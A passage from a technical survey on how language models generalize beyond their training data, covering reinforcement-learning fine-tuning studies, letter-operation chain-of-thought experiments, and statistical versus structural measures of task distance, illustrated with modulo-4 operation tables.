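Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, using 1,000 training problems in each experiment. According to *OMEGA*, Dziri's (2025) summary of the project, accuracy in the exploratory tests rose by an average of 38 percentage points on problems like those in training and 19 points on moderately harder ones. The gains didn't extend much further. After training on the four easiest levels of integer divisor problems, the model's accuracy on the fifth was still 3 percent.

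Accuracy on the compositional tests improved little or not at all in most cases, even when accuracy on the separate skills rose sharply. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the skills but couldn't combine them. That conclusion isn't always fair, because fine-tuning raised accuracy on pattern-matching problems from 6 to only 22 percent. A model that usually fails at pattern matching would be expected to fail a task that is half pattern matching.

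The polynomial example asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found the real roots of both polynomials, as in training, and looked for shared ones would find none and might conclude that the answer is 1. The problem therefore needs something that neither training skill supplies, and fine-tuning brought no improvement on this pairing.

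Models have done better at combining skills in other experiments. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that was again trained by reinforcement learning, this time to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. It solved 60 to 70 percent of tasks that combined features it had not seen together, such as gravity in a moving box, up from almost none before training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks of combined skills, rewarding correct outcomes was more effective than training models to imitate worked solutions. The weak result in OMEGA may therefore be due more to the skills it tested and its training method than to a general limit.

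Fine-tuning usually left accuracy on the transformative tests near zero. The clearest exception was the matrix-rank setting, where the model had solved about 70 percent of the test problems before fine-tuning, and training on ordinary rank problems lowered this by 30 percentage points. This is good evidence that narrow training can replace a strategy that already worked. It also shows that problems can require an approach not used in the fine-tuning examples without being new to the model, which may have seen similar problems in its original training.

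Results from 2026 support the same conclusion, but they come from 7-billion-parameter models and don't show how the leading models of that year would do. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested one such model on 100 transformative problems, with 32 tries at each. The model solved 42 before any reinforcement learning, and another 34 went unsolved by every trained version, so reinforcement learning could make a difference on only about 24. On 100 compositional problems, the model solved 56 both before and after standard reinforcement learning, and 60 when the training also encouraged novelty. These scores are not comparable with the single-try scores from 2025 because each model had 32 tries.

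### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch to remove uncertainty about earlier training. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. Their models, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, learned to apply operations to short strings of letters and write out each step. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instructions F1 F2, a model should write NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

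| What is new in the test | Example of training | Example of test | Whole solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| The combination | F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Both operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

The zeros in the last two rows were unavoidable. If F2 never appears in training, the model has no way to learn what it means, so no method can score much above zero. These tests are like asking for an unseen entry in the operation table of a random magma.

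The new combination is a real test because training includes each operation in both first and second position. Given APPL and F2 F2, the model correctly writes PPLA as its first step but then fails to reach the correct answer, PLAP. Zhao and colleagues think it copies the nearest solution from its training, which here would give CCYN, the answer to F1 F2.

The few correct answers support this. The copied answer is right only if the string alternates between two letters 13 places apart, as in ANAN. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings do so, or 0.006 percent, which rounds to the reported 0.01 percent. The model may therefore have combined the operations correctly only by coincidence.

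Models trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 made the opposite error, getting every answer right but every written step wrong. They carried out the operations in the familiar order, which gave the same answer because F1 and F2 commute. When the researchers used two operations that don't commute, moving the first letter to the end and reversing the string, answer accuracy fell to zero. This is one of the few tests in which relaxing an algebraic law directly shows what a language model's strategy depends on.

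Accuracy also fell sharply when tests changed the length or format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters entirely right, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. Random changes to the prompt also lowered accuracy. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since nobody can recover a deleted letter, but adding a meaningless symbol lowered accuracy the most, even though it removed no information.

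### What the discrepancy score adds

Zhao and colleagues argue that a model's success depends on how far a question departs from its training data, and propose a score for each kind of departure. For tasks, the score is

T = α × (letters in positions where they never appeared) + β × (operations never seen) + γ × (1 if the combination is new, and 0 if not),

where α, β and γ are positive weights. The four rows of the table above score 0, γ, β + γ and 2β + γ, so they come out in the same order whatever the weights. The models' output also moved further from the correct solution in that order. But nearly all of the loss in accuracy came with the first departure, and the later rows had a ceiling near zero, so this is weak support for the score.

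The score also doesn't account for operations that commute. Going from F1 F2 to F2 F1 adds only a new combination, so it scores γ, the same as the new combination in the table. Yet the models gave the right answer 100 percent of the time in the first case and 0.01 percent in the second. The score fits these results only if a correct answer with the wrong steps counts as a failure.

The researchers also state a theorem about T. If π is the probability of a fully correct solution, then above some threshold τ,

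π ≤ e^(−κ(T − τ)),

where κ is a positive constant. To prove this, they assume that each unfamiliar feature independently multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1. The exponential decline therefore follows almost directly from the assumption, and the experiments don't test whether failures are independent.

The threshold doesn't exist either. In the proof, τ is ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the chance of success on familiar tasks. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so τ is at most zero, while T is at least zero. The bound on success therefore starts to fall with the first unfamiliar feature.

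Zhao and colleagues propose that the error rate is lowest at the training length and rises towards 100 percent on either side, in the shape of an upside-down bell. They describe this curve as a modelling choice, not a proved result. The exact scores can't test the curve's shape, because they are 100 percent at length four and zero at every other length tried. The format score depends on the similarity between two prompts, measured after a separate program turns their text into numbers. The researchers expect added noise to lower this similarity.

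A more general theorem connects these scores to statistics. It uses total variation distance, Δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of cases. Δ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the loss on a question is always between 0 and B, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

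where n is the number of training examples. The proof treats the model as fixed before anyone draws the examples, but a trained model depends on them. A network that has memorized 10,000 examples shows why this matters. Its training loss is close to zero, and if the test cases come from the same source, Δ is zero too. With δ at 0.05, the theorem would limit its test loss to about 0.012B, but before grokking such a network can get nearly every new case wrong.

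Even a corrected version of the bound couldn't rank most of these tests. Tests with unseen combinations or lengths have no overlap with the training data, so Δ is 1 for all of them and the bound is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss. The bound is also only an upper limit on loss, so it can't show that a model must fail.

### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Zhao and colleagues say their findings extend to large models, because the same pattern appeared at every size they trained. They also fine-tuned two existing models on the letter tasks. On new combinations of operations, Llama 3 8B got 8.52 percent of solutions right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01 percent. Neither got any right when an operation was new.

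These results are better evidence about narrow training than about model size. Each model saw at most a handful of combinations, so training did little to favor a general method for combining operations. Fine-tuning an existing model on such a narrow task may also suppress abilities it already had, as happened with matrix rank in OMEGA. The models quickly learned the unseen task once it made up about 0.015 percent of the fine-tuning data, which suggests that they already had most of what it required.

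A more important difference is that Zhao and colleagues' models never received the rules in words and had to infer what F2 meant from examples, whereas Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to add in base 9. The natural comparison would be to explain F1 and F2 to a large model that had not been fine-tuned and ask it to carry out F2 F2.

Experiments with written game rules come close to testing this. In *Automatically testing the out-of-distribution reasoning capabilities of LLMs/AGI systems*, Vonderlind (2024) generated new grid games and found that three prominent language models did far worse on them than on tic-tac-toe. However, tic-tac-toe is both very simple and very familiar, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each.

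In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the complete rules of 35 games as logical statements and had them work out the position after a move. Averaged over the games, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right 95.6 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.6 percent, GPT-OSS 120B 80.6 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 31.3 percent. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85 percent.

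Many of these games are familiar, so a model might recognize the word "rook" and ignore the written rule. To check for this, Świechowski and colleagues also replaced the names in the rules with numbered labels, unrelated words or random strings. Three of the four models generally did well in most settings. Familiar patterns alone can't easily explain this result, which suggests that large models can apply rules they are given, though not perfectly.

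As in the Horde games, small error rates add up, and accuracy fell as the number of moves grew. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In the state-tracking experiments described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 also fell to chance accuracy on long sequences of simple additions or swaps.

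## How can the distance between two tasks be measured?

Researchers can measure the distance between two tasks by comparing only samples of their data (a statistical shift metric), by comparing their rules, laws or parts (a structural distance), or by tracking how far a network has to change to get from one task to the other. Two tasks can be identical by one measure and far apart by another, mostly because the measures take different inputs.

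The modified grid from the first section is addition modulo 4 with the answers 0 and 2 swapped wherever both numbers are even. Swapping them wherever both numbers are odd gives XOR instead. Each change affects four of the 16 cells, but XOR is still a group, whereas the modified grid has no identity and is associative for only half of all triples. A measure that puts both grids at the same distance from addition can't detect the loss of associativity or of the identity.

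### Measures that use only data

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, give it as

KL(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two tasks' answer distributions is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Under addition modulo 4, each answer has a frequency of 1/4. Under multiplication modulo 4, the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have frequencies of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence of addition from multiplication is ¼ × (−1 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.25. The modified grid has the same answer frequencies as addition, so its divergence from addition is zero.

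The result changes completely if each outcome is a whole entry, meaning a question together with its answer. The entry 0 ∗ 0 = 0 occurs in addition but never in the modified grid, and one such entry is enough to make the KL divergence infinite. Cody and colleagues also use the Hellinger distance, which always lies between 0 and 1:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)².

Addition and the modified grid each have four entries that the other lacks. Each of these eight entries adds 1/16 to the sum, so H = 0.5.

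Cody and colleagues measure the change in the inputs separately from the change in the answers given the inputs. The inputs are the same for addition and the modified grid. The Hellinger distance between the answers to each question is 1 for four questions and 0 for the other 12. Real data rarely come with known probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by fitting combinations of bell curves to sensor readings from a hydraulic actuator before and after a rebuild.

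Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues introduced in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), works directly from samples. It is the largest difference in average value between the two datasets that any function from a limited class can produce. The user chooses the class by supplying a kernel k, which scores the similarity of any two items. *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026) writes the square of the MMD as three averages:

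MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

Here X and X′ are independent draws from one dataset, and Y and Y′ from the other. Let k be 1 if two entries are identical and 0 otherwise. Two draws from the same grid match with probability 1/16, and a draw from addition matches a draw from the modified grid with probability 12/256. MMD² is therefore 1/16 + 1/16 − 24/256 = 1/32, compared with 1/8 for two grids with no entries in common.

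A different kernel can miss the change. If k counts how many of the three symbols match between two entries, all three averages are 0.75 and MMD is zero. In its estimates from samples, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) leaves out comparisons of an item with itself because they would inflate the result.

### Means, covariances and classifiers

The Fréchet distance uses only the mean and covariance of each dataset's features. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, used it to compare generated images with real ones. Their features were the activity in a late layer of Inception-v3, a network that had already learned to classify images. If the features have means m and m_w and covariance matrices C and C_w, then

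d² = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is just the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Treating the answers as numbers, addition has a mean of 1.5 and multiplication a mean of 1. Both have a variance of 1.25, so d = 0.5. The distance between addition and the modified grid is zero.

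Including the questions may not help. Suppose there are 12 features, one for each of the four numbers in each of an entry's three positions. In any grid with cancellation, knowing one number in an entry gives no information about either of the others taken alone. All such grids of the same size therefore have identical means and covariances, and the Fréchet distance between them is zero. But a single feature can reveal the difference if it is 1 when the answer is the ordinary sum and 0 otherwise. Its mean falls from 1 to 3/4 and its variance rises from 0 to 3/16, so d² = 1/16 + 3/16 = 1/4. However, choosing that feature requires knowing the original rule.

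Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart avoids having to choose features by hand. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every item from one dataset 0 and every item from the other 1.
2. Mix the items and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, which should be close to 50 percent if the datasets have the same distribution.
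5. Calculate how likely such an accuracy would be by chance.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) converts the classifier's error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 at chance and 2 for a perfect classifier. Given only questions, no classifier can tell addition from the modified grid, so the distance is 0. Given whole entries, the best classifier can identify a quarter of them with certainty and has to guess on the rest, so its error rate is 3/8 and the distance is 0.5.

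Ganin and colleagues compare only the inputs, because their method is for new tasks without known answers. They start from a theorem that limits the error on the new task to the sum of the error on the old task, the distance between the inputs, some terms for sample size, and a term β. β is at least the lowest combined error that any one classifier in the chosen class can achieve on both tasks. For addition and the modified grid, the distance between inputs is zero and β accounts for the whole difference. On each of the four changed questions, any fixed answer is wrong for at least one grid, so β is at least 4/16. Nobody can calculate β without the new task's answers. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) likewise warns that making two datasets look alike doesn't ensure that the items within each class match.

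### Laws, entries and triples

The simplest structural distance is the number of laws that hold for the first task but not for the second. Of associativity, commutativity, identity and cancellation, which all hold for addition, the modified grid breaks two, multiplication breaks one and XOR breaks none. The count depends on which laws are included. Adding the left-alternative and flexible laws raises the modified grid's count to three, because it breaks the left-alternative law but not the flexible law. A law that fails once also counts the same as a law that fails almost everywhere.

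Another option is to count the cells where two operations, ∘ and ∗, disagree:

share changed = (number of pairs with a ∘ b ≠ a ∗ b) / n².

The modified grid and XOR each differ from addition in 4 of the 16 cells, the smallest change that keeps cancellation. Changing one cell forces another change in the same row and another in the same column, so at least two rows must each change in at least two cells.

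Changing a small share of the entries in a group's multiplication table can produce a different group. *On the distance between non-isomorphic groups* (Ivanyos, Le Gall and Yoshida, 2011) proves that the tables of two groups of the same size differ in at least 2/9 of their entries unless one group is a renamed version of the other. Addition modulo 4 and XOR differ in 1/4, slightly above this bound. *Closest multiplication tables of groups* (2015) notes that other pairs of groups whose size is a power of 2 also differ in exactly 1/4 of their entries.

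The names given to elements can badly distort this measure. Swapping the names 0 and 1 throughout addition modulo 4 changes 15 of the 16 entries in its table, even though the operation is the same. Ivanyos and colleagues avoid this problem by matching the elements in whatever way gives the greatest overlap.

Renaming makes no difference to the share of triples that associate:

α = (number of triples with (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z)) / n³.

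Let α be the fraction of triples (a, b, c) that are associative, meaning (a ∗ b) ∗ c = a ∗ (b ∗ c). It is 64/64 for addition and XOR but 32/64 for the modified grid. If an operation on n elements has cancellation, α is at least 1/n². *Maximal nonassociativity via fields* shows that every element c then has its own associative triple (y, c, x), where y ∗ c = c and c ∗ x = c, because both ways of placing the brackets give c. At least n of the n³ triples are therefore associative.

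Changing 1 percent of the entries in a group's multiplication table can make associativity fail for at most 4 percent of triples. This is because checking a triple takes four products, and across all triples, each of the four uses every entry in the table equally often.

Gowers and Long (2019) prove a result in the other direction in *Partial associativity and rough approximate groups*. If an operation has cancellation and some fixed share of its triples associate, then a substantial part of its grid must approximately match part of a group's grid, meaning that the products are close under some measure of distance between the group's elements. An operation in which half the triples associate is therefore not arbitrary, even when it has thousands of elements.

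### New combinations of familiar rules

Sentences and programs are too numerous to fit in a grid, so researchers compare the combinations of parts that occur in them. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generated 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies connected with them, from 443 rules. Each question comes with a database query that would find the answer. The researchers call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. If a compound has frequency p in training and q in the test, then

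compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9.

Atom divergence has the same form, but with both exponents equal to 0.5. The researchers look for splits with high compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02, so that the test contains familiar rules in unfamiliar combinations.

A small case shows why the exponents for compounds are so unequal. Suppose there are two kinds of question and two verbs:

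| Compound | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed … ? | 49% | 0% |
| Did … produce … ? | 49% | 0% |
| Who produced … ? | 1% | 50% |
| Did … direct … ? | 1% | 50% |

Each kind of question and each verb accounts for half of each set, so atom divergence is zero. The first two compounds add nothing to the sum because q is zero. The last two each add 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.34, which gives a compound divergence of about 0.32. If the last two never occurred in training, the divergence would be 1. Raising a frequency to the power 0.1 leaves zero at zero but turns 0.01 into 0.63, so the divergence depends mostly on whether a test compound occurs in training at all. With both exponents at 0.5, it would be 0.86, much closer to the value for compounds that never occur in training.

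Compound divergence isn't symmetric. If the training and test sets were swapped, it would be 0.97, because 98 percent of the test set would then consist of compounds that never occur in training.

Large compounds contain smaller ones, so the same novelty could be counted twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore give a compound less weight if it usually occurs inside one particular larger compound. If 60 percent of its occurrences are inside that larger compound, its weight is 0.4, and if all of them are, its weight is zero. On their dataset, a random split has a compound divergence of 0. Training on short questions and testing on long ones gives 0.06, and splitting by query length gives 0.18. The splits they built to maximize compound divergence reach about 0.7.

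This method requires the rules that generated each question, which nobody has for questions written by people. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, avoid this requirement by using only the structure of the target programs. For example, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. Instead of limiting atom divergence, they require every atom to occur at least once in training.

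### One test program at a time

Compound divergence gives a single number for a whole dataset. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, propose a score for individual test programs. They draw each program as a graph in which every function is connected to its arguments, and neighbouring arguments are connected to each other. A local structure is a connected piece of this graph with two to four symbols. Its similarity to another local structure is 1 if they are identical. If they have the same shape and differ in exactly one symbol, the similarity is that of the two differing symbols. Otherwise it is 0. The score is

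easiness = min over test structures s of (max over training structures t of similarity(s, t)).

In words, find the closest training structure to each structure in the test program, then take the worst of these matches.

Two symbols are similar if they occur in similar places. In one of Bogin and colleagues' examples, "exists" and "most" have the same parents in the training programs, so their parent similarity is 100 percent. They have two distinct children between them and share one, so their child similarity is 50 percent. The average of the parent and child similarities, leaving neighbours aside, is 75 percent.

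Suppose the child they don't share is "filter", which occurs in training under "exists" but never under "most". A test program with "filter" under "most" contains a new structure, but changing one symbol makes that structure familiar. If no other training structure is closer and the rest of the program is familiar, the program's easiness is 0.75. Adding one structure that resembles nothing in training would reduce the score to 0, even if everything else was familiar. Unlike compound divergence, easiness doesn't depend on how often each structure occurs.

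### Circuit size and depth

Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, measure how much computation a task requires. They represent an algebraic expression as a circuit, in which numbers and variables feed into gates that add or multiply two inputs. The circuit's size is its number of connections, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Its degree is the highest power in the expression. A variable has degree 1, a sum has the larger of its two inputs' degrees, and a product has the two degrees added together.

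The expressions ((w + x) + y) + z and (w + x) + (y + z) both have size 6, but the first has depth 3 and the second depth 2. Associativity makes them equal, so anyone adding four numbers can use the shallower circuit. In the modified grid, the two can differ. If w, x and y are 0 and z is 1, the first gives 1 and the second gives 3.

Ito and colleagues define circuit divergence as the difference between training and test problems in properties such as size, depth, degree, the number of variables and the range of input numbers. They keep these properties separate because a single measure like compound divergence can't show which kind of difficulty has increased. For instance, a transformer's number of layers is more closely related to circuit depth than to circuit size.

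The grids have short formulas, all modulo 4:

| Operation | Formula | Size | Depth | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | a + b + 2ab | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Modified grid | a + b + 2(1 + a)(1 + b) | 12 | 4 | 2 |

By this measure, XOR is closer to addition than the modified grid is. But size and depth depend on the formula used to compute an operation. For example, x(y + z) has size 4, while the equivalent xy + xz has size 6. They also depend on the choice of gates. Binary hardware can compute XOR more easily than addition because XOR never carries a digit. Ito and colleagues also define their circuits for number systems in which every number except 0 has a multiplicative inverse. Arithmetic modulo 4 is not such a system, although connections can be counted in the same way.

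### Distances that depend on a learner

All the measures so far, apart from the error of a trained classifier, would be the same whichever model had to move between the tasks. Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, argue that a distance should reflect the model, partly because larger models are often easier to transfer. They train a classifier on one task, gradually turn that task into another and keep training as it changes. The distance is the length of the path the classifier takes, measured by how much its predictions change:

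length = ∫ √(2 KL(p_w, p_(w+dw))),

where p_w gives the predictions of a network with weights w. For images, they blend pairs of examples from the two tasks and search for the blend that makes the average path shortest. They also describe a simpler version that draws an example from the new task with probability τ and from the old one otherwise, while τ rises from 0 to 1.

The simpler version works for grids, where blending two symbols would make no sense. Imagine an ideal learner whose predictions always match the current mixture. On 12 questions, nothing changes. On each of the other four, the probability of the new answer rises from 0 to 1, and the path has length

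∫₀¹ dτ / √(τ(1 − τ)) = π.

The average over all 16 questions is π/4, or about 0.79. XOR and the modified grid are the same distance from addition for this learner because it can change each answer independently. A real network uses the same weights for many questions, so correcting its answer to 0 ∗ 0 may change other answers and lengthen the path. For such a network, XOR and the modified grid could be at different distances from addition.

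The distance between two tasks can also depend on direction. For example, Gao and Chaudhari note that moving from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, to CIFAR-10, a smaller one with ten classes, is easier than moving the other way. The number of training rounds a model needs would also measure distance for a learner, but they point out that this number can change with the training settings.

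### Where the two kinds overlap

The next table compares the two altered grids with addition modulo 4. It assumes that all 16 questions are equally likely.

| Measure | Modified grid | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, answers only | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence, whole entries | infinite | infinite |
| Hellinger distance, whole entries | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MMD², exact-match kernel, whole entries | 1/32 | 1/32 |
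| Fréchet distance, 12 symbol features | 0 | 0 |
| Best classifier's error, questions only | 50% | 50% |
| Best classifier's error, whole entries | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Laws dropped, out of four | 2 | 0 |
| Entries changed | 4 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Associative triples lost | 32 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Compound divergence, entries as compounds | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Increase in circuit size and depth | 10 and 3 | 6 and 2 |

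Several statistics computed on whole entries are the share of changed entries in another form, so the dividing line in this table isn't between statistical and structural measures. The squared Hellinger distance is 1/4, equal to that share, and MMD² with the exact-match kernel is always an eighth of the share for grids of this size.

Compound divergence is itself a statistical divergence. With both exponents at 0.5, Keysers and colleagues' formula is the square of the Hellinger distance that Cody and colleagues use. It captures structure through the choice of which atoms and compounds to count, and that choice requires knowing the rules. If each symbol in its position is an atom and each whole entry is a compound, the modified grid has an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 0.25. XOR has the same values, so even this structural measure can't detect the loss of associativity.

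What separates the grids is a comparison of several entries at once. Associativity relates up to four products, so no measure that treats each entry as a separate item can test for it. The limitation is even clearer in Todd and colleagues' experiments, where the letters change meaning from one sequence to the next. A single fact then reveals only which of its letters are the same:

| Pattern | Addition | Modified grid | XOR |
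|---|---|---|---|
| xx = x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| xx = y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| xy = x | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| xy = y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| xy = z | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three operations have the same counts. If the items are single facts with randomly assigned letters, every statistical shift metric gives a distance of zero, with or without the answers.

Two facts from the same sequence can be enough to reveal the difference. In the modified grid, 0 ∗ 1 = 1 and 0 ∗ 2 = 0, which have the patterns xy = y and xz = x. No group can contain both, because the first makes x the identity, so xz would have to equal z. A classifier given whole sequences could learn to recognize such pairs without explicit information about associativity or identities.

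## Do structural distances predict failure better than statistical ones?

Structural distances have predicted failure well in some studies of language, and statistical distances have in some studies of images. But nearly all of these studies compared measures of the same kind, or compared a structural distance with something as simple as length, so we can't tell from them which kind is better. They do suggest that a measure works best when it compares each test case with the most similar training cases, and that failure depends on the variety of the training tasks as well as on distance.

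Researchers usually report these results as correlations. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line based on the distance accounts for, so if r is 0.9, the line accounts for 81 percent of the variation.

### Questions and programs

Keysers and colleagues divided their questions about films into training and test sets many times, choosing splits whose compound divergence ranged from 0 to about 0.7. On each split they trained an LSTM and two kinds of transformer from scratch. All three got more than 97 percent of the database queries right on random splits, but only 15 to 19 percent on the splits with the highest divergence. Compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy, while the ratio between the average lengths of training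 and test examples accounted for only 11 to 22 percent.

This comparison favoured compound divergence because the researchers chose most of the splits to cover its full range, while length varied mainly as a side effect. A quantity that hardly varies can't explain much of the difference in performance between splits, even if a large change in it would greatly reduce performance. When the researchers deliberately put the longest queries in the test set, the networks did worse than that split's compound divergence of 0.18 would suggest.

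Bogin and colleagues used splits that were not chosen to maximize compound divergence. They fine-tuned four pretrained language models on each split, then correlated the models' average accuracy with the average easiness of the test programs. A program's easiness depends on how closely each of its small pieces matches something in training. The COVR dataset consists of artificial questions, such as how many grey cats are looking at a mouse, and the Overnight dataset covers several everyday subjects.

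| Measure | COVR, 124 splits | Overnight, 50 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Easiness, pieces of two symbols | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Easiness, pieces of up to three | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Easiness, pieces of up to four | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Compound divergence, sign reversed | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Every version of easiness beat compound divergence on both datasets, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best version afterwards. Each COVR split held out particular grammatical structures, which may have helped a measure that detects unseen structures. But easiness did even better on Overnight, where the researchers split the programs at random by template.

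Compound divergence accounted for only 13 and 36 percent of the variation here, far less than Keysers and colleagues found. The two studies used different datasets and slightly different versions of the measure, but part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the splits. A high R² on splits built around a measure is weak evidence that the measure will do as well on other splits.

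Bogin and colleagues also tested whether easiness predicts success on individual questions. Suppose we pick one question that most of the models got right and one that most got wrong. The next table shows the percentage of such pairs in which each score ranks the first question as easier. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Symbols connected in the program's structure | Symbols adjacent in the written program | Length |
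|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 93.3 | 88.5 | 49.7 |
| Overnight, artificial wording | 84.6 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| Overnight, natural wording | 67.9 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Schema2QA | 78.9 | 69.7 | 43.4 |
| ATIS | 75.8 | 69.9 | 47.4 |

The first two scores apply almost the same formula to pairs of symbols, but the first uses information about how the symbols fit together, while the second treats the program as a plain string. This comparison comes closer than any other in these studies to isolating the value of structure. The structural score predicted failure better on every dataset, though only narrowly on COVR. Both scores require the correct program for each test question, so nobody could use them on questions whose answers are unknown.

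The errors support this explanation. When a model failed on a COVR program containing an unseen pair of connected symbols, its first mistake came at the second symbol of such a pair 76.5 percent of the time. On the other datasets, the figure was between 28 and 45 percent.

The researchers then used the measure to make new splits by picking a structure and moving every program that contained it, or a similar structure, into the test set. In one version, accuracy on COVR fell from 94.6 percent on ordinary splits to 19.7 percent on the new ones, and accuracy on Overnight fell from 54.2 to 8.4 percent. When they left about half of the similar structures in training, accuracy was 92.6 percent on COVR and 38.6 percent on Overnight. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers used the measure to predict which splits would be hard before anyone trained a model on them.

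It still failed on some splits. The standard deviation on the new COVR splits was 34.6 points, close to the maximum of 39.8 possible with an average of 19.7, so most results must have been near zero and a few near 100 percent.

### Equal distances with unequal difficulty

Splits that differ greatly in difficulty can also have almost the same compound divergence. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) used the same film questions for a simpler task, dependency parsing, which marks how the words in a question relate to one another, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. The table compares the share of questions the parser got right with the accuracy of one of the transformers that wrote database queries.

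| Split | Compound divergence | Dependency parser | Query-writing transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| First maximum-divergence split | 0.69 | 96.6% | 37.4% |
| Second | 0.71 | 71.4% | 8.1% |
| Third | 0.70 | 56.8% | 11.3% |

The parser averaged 75 percent on the three hard splits, 25 points below the random split. The gap between the easiest and hardest of the three was 40 points, even though their compound divergences were almost identical. The hardest split was also different for the two programs, so no single number for each split could have ranked the splits correctly for both. Among the splits with lower divergence, the parser did better on those at 0.4 than on those at 0.2 and 0.3.

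Goodwin and colleagues looked for another general measure that would separate the three splits, but neither the distance between the distributions of grammatical constructions nor the share of unseen constructions did. A few constructions seemed to cause most of the errors. For example, three related patterns ask whether one noun is another, as in "Was an art director of Palm County a person?" The training data for the second and third splits contained none of these patterns. The training data for the first contained 367 examples of one of them, and the parser trained on it also handled the other two. Similarly, a parser trained on data that included lists of three names after "of" could handle lists of four.

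Both cases fit the idea that an unseen structure is easy if training contains something similar, although Goodwin and colleagues didn't calculate an easiness score. Removing all test questions with the most troublesome constructions raised accuracy to 92.5 percent on the second split and 93.1 percent on the third. These figures overstate the role of those constructions, because the researchers chose which constructions to remove by looking at the parser's errors, and the removal discarded 29 percent of the questions in the second split and 52 percent in the third.

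In another recent experiment the relationship was reversed, with transformers doing better when compound divergence was higher. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports correlations between compound divergence and accuracy of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.89 across groups of 24, 20 and 30 datasets.

The likely explanation is that the datasets also differed in how many types of verb or phrase they contained. More types in training can help a model generalize while also raising compound divergence. Suppose one compound makes up a tenth of the training data and half of the test, and the rest of the test is new. Compound divergence is then 0.57. If the training data become ten times as varied, so that the compound makes up only a hundredth of them, divergence rises to 0.66, although no part of the test has become less familiar. Atom divergence also varied across these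 datasets, whereas Keysers and colleagues kept it at or below 0.02, so the result doesn't directly contradict theirs.

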